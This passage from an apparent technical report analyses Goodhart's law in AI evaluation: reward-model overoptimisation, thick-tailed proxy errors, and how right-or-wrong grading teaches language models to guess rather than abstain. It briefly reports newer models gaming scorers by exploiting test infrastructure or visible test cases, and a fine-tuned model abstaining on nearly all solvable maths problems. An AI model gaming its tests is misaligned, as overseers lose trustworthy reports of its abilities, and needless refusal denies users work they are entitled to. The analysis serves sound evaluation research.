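In the adversarial form, someone games the score. A company that sells training data might find out which benchmark its customer uses and slip reworded test questions into the data. Developers who compete for rank have a similar motive.

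### How much of a winning score is luck?

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a developer tests several versions of a model, and that for each version

score = quality + error

Quality and error both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the error averages zero, and neither depends on the other. The best estimate of a version's quality from its score is then a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of quality and score, which measures how far they vary together, divided by the variance of the score. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, or spread.) Because the error is unrelated to quality, that covariance is just the variance of quality. The variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. Therefore

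expected quality gain = score gain × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

where both gains are relative to the average version.

Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 20 versions of a model, where quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variances, 4 and 2.25, add up to 6.25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.7 points above average. Quality accounts for 4/6.25, or 64%, of the variance in scores, so only about 3.0 of those points reflect quality. The winner will probably score lower on new questions, although the model has not changed.

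Now suppose that all 20 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The winner still scores about 2.8 points above average, even though it is no better than the others.

The developer can make the first test more reliable by running it four times on each version and averaging the results, which halves the error spread to 0.75 points. The winner's score is then less impressive, at 4.0 points above average, but 3.5 of those points are real and the model is better. Averaging can't remove an error that repeats in every run, like the one in Test X.

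*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes" and discount each score by the ratio above. When every version has the same error spread, the discount lowers the developer's expectations but doesn't change which version ranks first. It can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. With the same quality spread, a version that scores 5 points above average on a test with an error spread of 3 has an expected gain of 1.5 points. A version that scores 3 points above average with an error spread of 1 is the better choice, because its expected gain is 2.4 points.

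Under these assumptions, selecting the highest scorer from a larger number of versions keeps raising quality along with the score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 versions would score about 8.1 points above average. Of those points, 5.2 would reflect real quality and the rest would be noise. If quality falls while the score rises, a different kind of error must be responsible.

### Overoptimising a reward model

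Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured such a fall in an experiment on GPT-3 models, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to know how far a developer can push a language model towards a reward model's preferences before the answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, called it the gold model, and treated its score as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

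Gao and colleagues defined the distance, *d*, that optimisation had moved the language model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the KL divergence, one takes the answers that the changed model gives, works out how many times likelier each has become, and averages the natural logarithms of those ratios. If the changed model gives only a tenth of the original answers, and each has become ten times as likely, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3. Choosing the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

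The proxy score rose with distance, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to best-of-n selection and another to reinforcement learning. In both curves, *a* determines the initial gain and *b* how soon the decline sets in, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
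|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | *d*(*a* − *b* *d*) | *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) |
| Slope | *a* − 2*b* *d* | *a* − *b* − *b* log *d* |
| Distance at the peak | *a*/(2*b*) | e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | *a*²/(4*b*) | *b* e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | *a*/*b* | e^(*a*/*b*) |

For illustration, if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 in best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The score would fall back to its starting value at a distance of 5, but that would take around 200 billion answers, so it is hard to push best-of-n selection that far. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, its gold score peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and returns to its starting value at about 12.

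Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the decline came later. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point, but this did no better than stopping training early.

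Regressional error of the kind calculated above can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues suspected the extremal form, in which the answers had moved away from those the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial form, but warned that more capable models might not follow the same pattern. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR of newer models gaming their scorers by exploiting the test infrastructure or visible test cases instead of doing the task.

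The experiment also left out the gap between what people label as good and what they want. A person may prefer an answer that only looks right, but the gold model's score could not be wrong in this way because the experiment defined quality as that score.

### What later experiments added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in preference tuning that uses no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of the answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. GPT-4 is a judge model with its own biases, so the result is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the claim that people would have liked the answers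 less.

Developers can also collect new preferences and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues predicted, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds would add *b* *d* log *k* to the gold score, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, but by less with each round.

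The 2022 experiment did not produce a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. Their reasoning resembles the best-of-20 calculation. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so the data can't help a developer find anything better than the best of those, and the best of many normal draws rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. A developer with more data can afford to move the model further, but the KL limit should grow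 only with log *M*.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a formula in which the gain is proportional to the number of comparisons. But a formula based on log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, so the square root fits that proxy's data only slightly better. Its advantage is clearer for the larger proxies. The team has not yet tested the rule with human preferences, or by training a language model instead of selecting and reweighting its answers.

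### Why rare, large errors matter most

The calculation with 20 versions assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. Each answer's score is its quality plus an error, and a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 5, a good answer needs an error above 4 to pass, and a bad one needs an error above 5. The share of good answers among those that pass therefore depends on how much rarer errors above 5 are than errors above 4. The table compares three kinds of error. Normal errors have a spread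 of 1. Exponential errors become 2.7 times rarer with each extra point. Power-law errors are at least 1 and become eight times rarer each time their size doubles.

| Threshold | Good answers with normal errors (%) | With exponential errors (%) | With power-law errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 89 |
| 3 | 94 | 73 | 77 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 66 |
| 11 | over 99.9 | 73 | 57 |

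With normal errors, raising the threshold keeps helping. With exponential errors, raising it helps up to a point and then makes no difference, because the larger error a bad answer needs to pass is always 2.7 times rarer than the error a good answer needs. With power-law errors, a moderate threshold works very well, but a high one undoes the benefit. An answer that scores above 11 must have had a huge error, and since good and bad answers are about equally likely to have one, choosing the highest scores is almost the same as choosing at random.

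El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that how well a score guides selection depends on how common very large errors are relative to exceptional quality. If exceptional quality is more common, the highest scores mostly reflect quality, and the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

This is a problem for anyone who judges a proxy by its correlation with quality, as many studies of reward models do, because correlation mostly describes ordinary candidates rather than the extraordinary ones that optimisation selects. In the best-of-20 example, score and quality had a correlation of 0.8, and keeping only the top 5% worked well. When errors have thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping less than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.9. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

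The cases so far assume that the error is independent of quality, so optimisation can at worst leave quality where it started. If the error depends on quality, optimisation can make quality worse than it was at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the thickest error tails. The expected quality of the top scorers then falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors go with the lowest quality, and quality falls towards its minimum. A thinner error tail makes quality fall faster in this case, so thin tails don't guarantee safety when the error depends on quality.

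### Does a KL penalty prevent this?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a penalty on KL divergence from the original model protects a developer from errors like these. They prove that if the error has a thin tail and is independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If the error has a thick tail, a model can earn an enormous average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and performing no better. It can do this by very occasionally giving an answer with an astronomical reward, which barely changes its overall behaviour and so incurs only a tiny penalty.

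They then looked for thick tails in two public reward models, by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and by searching for texts with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked thin-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. A model that produced the best text from the search 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13, which is too little to be worth exploiting. A stronger search might have found a text that was worth exploiting.

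If thin tails were enough, the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and quality were linked, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had thicker tails. They give an example in which a slight link is enough. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The error has a thin tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But a score above 6 is more than a million times likelier to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an excellent one. Raising the threshold further does not help, because nearly all the answers that pass will still be middling.

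### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

In the simplest safe case, the score's error is small for everything that optimisation can reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from an error that is small only on the examples people have tested. If every reachable model's score is within 1 point of its quality, the top scorer's quality is at most 2 points below the best available, because error can add at most 1 point to the top scorer's score and take at most 1 point from the best model's. An exact check of a final answer comes close to this standard if the developer cares only about the final answer. Nobody knows such a bound for a reward model that scores essays.

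Without a cap on the reward, a developer can rely on its errors being thin-tailed and independent of quality, but independence is hard to establish, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. A cap rules out extremely large rewards, but it can introduce error where extreme values are real, as with the profits of a model that trades shares.

The remaining option is to stop training before quality starts to fall. The proxy's score can't show when that happens because it keeps rising, so the developer needs a separate measure that isn't used in training. Using that measure to choose when to stop makes it a target too, but choosing among a few dozen checkpoints optimizes it far less than training on it for thousands of steps would.

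Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. The curves above partly answer this, since Gao and colleagues predicted results far beyond their original data. But they had a gold score to fit, and a developer who had one would not need a proxy. Maier and colleagues are less convincing when they treat harmful divergence as the plausible default, on the grounds that unknown errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. Those conditions guarantee that optimisation stays safe however far it goes, but developers stop at some point, and the power-law example shows that moderate optimisation can help a great deal even when the conditions are not met.

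### Goodhart's law as a diagnosis

People often invoke Goodhart's law when scores rise but users are unimpressed. Manheim and Garrabrant had already complained that wide use may have made the term ambiguous. Ulurmak and Kurban call the law's four forms "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because each requires evidence of its own mechanism.

Each form would leave different evidence. A gain that came from lucky noise should shrink when the developer repeats the test with new questions. In the extremal form, an independent measure should improve under mild optimisation and get worse under strong optimisation. To show the causal form, a developer could change only the suspected feature, for instance by adding citations to existing answers, and see whether the score rises without any gain in accuracy. The adversarial form needs proof that a person or a model gamed the scorer. The score may also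 have been a poor measure from the start. Test X ranked the worse model first before anyone trained on it, so optimising for it less strongly would not help.

Researchers have not settled why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, while Kwa and colleagues attributed it to a link between error and quality. Both explanations could be true, but neither team ran an experiment to isolate the cause.

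## Does grading answers as right or wrong teach models to guess?

Most benchmarks of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring rule is a large part of why models still hallucinate. They explain how false statements arise in pretraining and why post-training fails to remove them.

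In training experiments, models that learn from a right-or-wrong reward almost stop abstaining, and a small change to the reward brings abstention back. It is harder to show that public leaderboards lead developers to train models this way.

### Where the false statements come from

Suppose that every sentence in the pretraining text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would still produce false ones, by comparing writing with an easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. In their test, half of the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are false ones drawn at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can take this test as it is. If it gives an answer a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible wrong answers, that counts as a verdict of "valid". They prove that

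share of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid answers to a question and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text.

A model might have learned the birthdays of 80% of the people in its training text and nothing about the birthdays of the other 20%. For those people it gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. Right dates make up half of the test statements about these people, so the model misclassifies half of 20%, or 10%, of all the statements. When the model has to name a date for each person, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, across all the people. The actual rate is 19.9%.

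A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but the training text usually gives an answer, so the model would predict the text badly and have a large *δ*. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If the model gave too much total probability to the answers it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make this kind of improvement. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Calibration is usually desirable, but here it brings a certain rate of error.

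For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from other facts, Kalai and colleagues also estimate a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors come from facts the model has never seen, since it could memorise a fact it has seen even once. The share of facts seen once is used to estimate how common the unseen ones are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, then about one in five of the next sightings will probably be of a new species.

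The formal guarantee is an error rate somewhat lower than the share of facts seen once in training. It subtracts three terms from that share: a small term for the number of possible answers, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ*. If 20% of facts are seen once, the guaranteed error rate before subtracting *δ* is only about 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with 100 million.

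Some false statements have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3. It was not missing any fact it needed, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, spelled out the word and counted one. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text.

Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their result applies to the pretrained model, and post-training could in principle teach it to abstain.

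### Why guessing wins

Suppose that a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the penalty sets the confidence that a model needs before it should answer:

| | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
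|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if confidence is above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Expected score at 40% confidence | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Expected score at 80% confidence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Expected score at 95% confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing a birthday at random has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. When unsure, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses. The guessing model always has higher accuracy, although most people would rather use the other.

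Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. (Their paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula, *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*, gives 3.) If a benchmark hides the penalty, the size its designers chose may determine whether a model that guesses often scores higher than one that often abstains. If the penalty is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when confidence is above it and abstain otherwise. An auditor can test whether a model follows this policy by changing the threshold and checking whether the model's errors change as they should.

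People seldom state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question, though, even about something like a drug dose. A test with stated penalties therefore measures whether a model can act on a threshold, and gives little evidence of how careful it is when nobody states one. Kalai and colleagues recognise that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they think it impractical because it varies with the problem, the product and the users. The developer still has to choose a default, which is possible if the model can judge its own confidence.

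Many good answers also don't fit any of the three grades. If a person was born on 12 October, a grader looking for the exact date would give no credit to "sometime in autumn", which is true and fairly useful, just as it would give none to "30 September", which is false. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" for this reason, but defend it as an improvement on two grades. The problem is worse for long answers, which can contain dozens of claims.

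### What current benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model marks open-ended answers from 1 to 10. They suspect that "I don't know" would still score lower there than a passable answer containing a false statement.

The sample is small, and the finding matters more for some of the nine benchmarks than for others. In a multiple-choice test such as MMLU-Pro, guessing a letter misleads nobody unless the model also learns to guess in ordinary conversation. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, so "I don't know" would make little sense as an answer. In SWE-bench, a model writes a software patch that must pass tests. A model that says it could not fix the bug would save a programmer some time, but it gets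 the same zero as one that confidently submits a broken patch.

OpenAI designed SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, partly to measure abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes three grades, correct, incorrect and not attempted, and says that an ideal model would leave alone the questions it isn't confident about. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper for general readers, gave the results of two of its models. The last four rows of this table are calculated from them:

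| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (%) | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong (%) | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained (%) | 1 | 52 |
| Score with *L* = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Score with *L* = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with *L* = 3 | −201 | −56 |
| F-score | 24 | 30 |

The older model scores two percentage points higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many false statements. A penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the ranking. But with a penalty of 1, a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both models, so a penalised score needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

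Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of a public collection of benchmark code, defines the F-score as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the share correct and *a* the share attempted, the F-score is 2*c*/(1 + *a*). One more guess raises it whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is 15%. It can never exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the models that score worst.

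A benchmark that grades abstentions separately can still be run in a way that discourages them. Google's SimpleQA Verified is a version of SimpleQA with a better answer key and fewer near-duplicate questions. The research institute Epoch AI runs it with an added prompt that tells the model "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*). This makes sense for comparing what models know, because a model that abstains often would otherwise appear to know less than one that guesses. It also meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a stated rule. But the resulting accuracy doesn't measure whether a model would tell a user that it doesn't know an answer.

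Kalai's team returned to SimpleQA for a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Their published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, tests four frontier models on the full set of questions under different instructions about abstaining. This can show whether the instructions change a model's behaviour. It can't show what a scoring rule does in training, because the models' parameters stay fixed.

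### Training with a reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards for training the same models. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule above with *L* = 1.

As in Mehta and Chen's training, the algorithm compares each attempt with its group's average. Suppose a model attempts a question four times, abstaining twice and answering wrongly twice. Under the right-or-wrong reward, all four attempts earn −1, so the model learns nothing. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.5. The abstentions are half a point above it and the wrong answers half a point below, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the model instead gives two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25. The abstention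 is below that average, so the model learns to answer the question.

The right-or-wrong reward also actively discourages abstention. Whenever a group contains a right answer, an abstention earns less than the group's average. A wrong answer does too, but only a guess has a chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on one set of factual questions and tested them on that benchmark and three others. In half of the tests, the models also received documents retrieved by a search. The table gives the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with the abstentions calculated from the other two:

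| Right / wrong / abstained (%) | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

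The right-or-wrong reward reduced abstention to 2% or less in all four cases, but it did not always increase false statements. With documents, Llama stopped abstaining but improved enough that its wrong answers still fell from 54.1% to 47.7%. Right-or-wrong grading therefore teaches models to guess, but whether they make more false statements depends on how much the same training improves their knowledge or use of documents.

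Models trained with the three-way reward were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate than those trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but their rate of false statements was 29 to 58 points lower. If a false statement does even a third as much harm as a right answer does good, the benefit outweighs the loss in every row. Some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them falsely.

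Before Wei and colleagues trained Llama, its responses already contained some signal about which questions it couldn't answer. When they sampled several responses to each question and took the most common one, the model made fewer false statements, answered more questions correctly, and abstained more often. After right-or-wrong training, it almost never abstained, however many responses they sampled, so the training had suppressed this useful signal.

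Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention with +0.5 and penalising it with −0.5. The model then scores more on average by answering only when its confidence is above 75% or 25% respectively, compared with 50% when abstaining scores 0. On the training benchmark, with documents provided, the model penalised for abstaining did so on 15.4% of questions, the neutral one on 24.0% and the rewarded one on 33.7%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward works best, because that model had the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones, 37.2, compared with 30.8 for the penalised model and 34.7 for the rewarded one. But that score also gives 0 for abstaining, so it favours the model trained on the same rule. If each abstention earned half a point in the final score, the rewarded model would get 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The experiment shows that developers can adjust how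 cautious a model is, but it doesn't establish which level of caution is best.

### The cost of abstaining too much

A model can also learn to give up on questions that it could answer. One of Wei and colleagues' baselines was R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if none was right, they made "I don't know" the correct answer for the model to imitate. After this training on factual questions, they tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

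| GSM8K | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| R-Tuning | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| Three-way reward | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

The R-Tuning model made the fewest false statements of the three, so anyone judging by false statements alone would have picked it, even though it was useless. The model trained with the three-way reward kept its mathematical ability, perhaps because that reward depends on the model's current attempts. As the model gets better at a question, abstaining on it no longer brings more reward than answering, whereas R-Tuning's labels are fixed from the start.

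A model trained with the three-way reward can still guess too often. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four factual benchmarks, the Llama model without documents cut its wrong answers from 64.7% to 16.0%, but it answered only 8.2% of questions correctly. It would have scored better under that reward by never answering.

### Rewarding a stated confidence

A model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers learns to answer when it is more than about 50% confident. That threshold may suit a pub quiz but be far too low for a pharmacist. If the model reported its confidence with each answer, users could choose their own thresholds.

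Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this. The reward is

*r* − (*q* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared part is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. Here are the rewards for an answer that has a 40% chance of being right:

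| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. Its expected reward is then *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. Some other ways of grading confidence fail even when combined with a point for being right. With the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn −0.19 on average, and a deliberately wrong one at zero confidence would earn 0.

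Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information. For comparison, they trained the same model with an ordinary reward of 1 or 0. They then measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy when answers with similar confidence are grouped together:

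| | Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. This isn't surprising, because its training didn't reward it for stating its confidence accurately. It is more telling that ordinary training made calibration on the other benchmarks worse than it had been before any reinforcement learning.

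Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same instructions to analyse its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Training a second model to predict whether the first is right also worked fairly well, but it requires running two models.

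A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always says "62% confident" has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Another measure is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HotpotQA, the Brier-trained model scored 0.69, which is better than the ordinary model's 0.50 but still far from reliable. Damani and colleagues also found that the Brier-trained model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

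### Reading a hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis on which NVIDIA tested Super, reports a hallucination rate that people often misread. It is

wrong answers / all answers that were not correct

and so it measures how often a model answers wrongly, when it does not get the question right, instead of abstaining. Wei and colleagues use the same name for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is a different number.

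The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded on the benchmark up to then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so a little under 39% of all its responses were false. The website says the rate shows what happens when the model goes beyond its training data, but the rate leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct, and may include wrong answers about facts that were in the data. It also calls the result "structurally inevitable", but Kalai and colleagues say the opposite about finished models.

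The same calculation can be applied to the two models that NVIDIA compared. NVIDIA gave the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate:

| AA-Omniscience | Right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | nearly 90 | about 38 | about 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0 | 95.9 | 52.7 | −7.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 26.2 | 30.0 | 22.1 | 4.1 |

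GPT-5.5's hallucination rate is about three times Super's, but it does not make three times as many false statements. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Super when each mistake loses 1 point, and Super overtakes it only when the penalty reaches about 2 points. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA ran its own tests and the figures for GPT-5.5 are second-hand.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gets better. A model that gets 26 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and abstains on 52 has a rate of 30% (22 of the 74 questions it didn't get right). If it then learns the answers to 34 of the questions it had abstained on, it gets 60 right, still gets 22 wrong and abstains on 18. Its rate rises to 55%, although it makes the same number of false statements and gets more than twice as many questions right. The rate is useful for judging how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, but it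 is a misleading measure of how often the model says something false.

### Are leaderboards to blame?

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination benchmarks won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing, so they want the main benchmarks to change. Guessing does raise accuracy, and training on a right-or-wrong reward does remove abstention. But nobody has directly shown that developers train models to guess because of the leaderboards. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they set the wrong incentives.

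Models may also guess for reasons other than benchmarks. Checking an answer against a key is an easy and reliable way to compute a reward, so developers might use right-or-wrong rewards even without leaderboards. People who compare two answers may also prefer the more confident one. And the incentive to score well on benchmarks can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions and was slightly less accurate than the model before it.

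A better test would be to add a penalty for wrong answers to a prominent leaderboard, state it in the prompt, and see whether developers who compete on that leaderboard then produce models that abstain more, including on questions where no penalty is stated. If the models abstained more only when the prompt mentioned a penalty, they would have learned the leaderboard's scoring rule but would still be guessing elsewhere.

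## Can the truth of long answers be scored well enough to train on?

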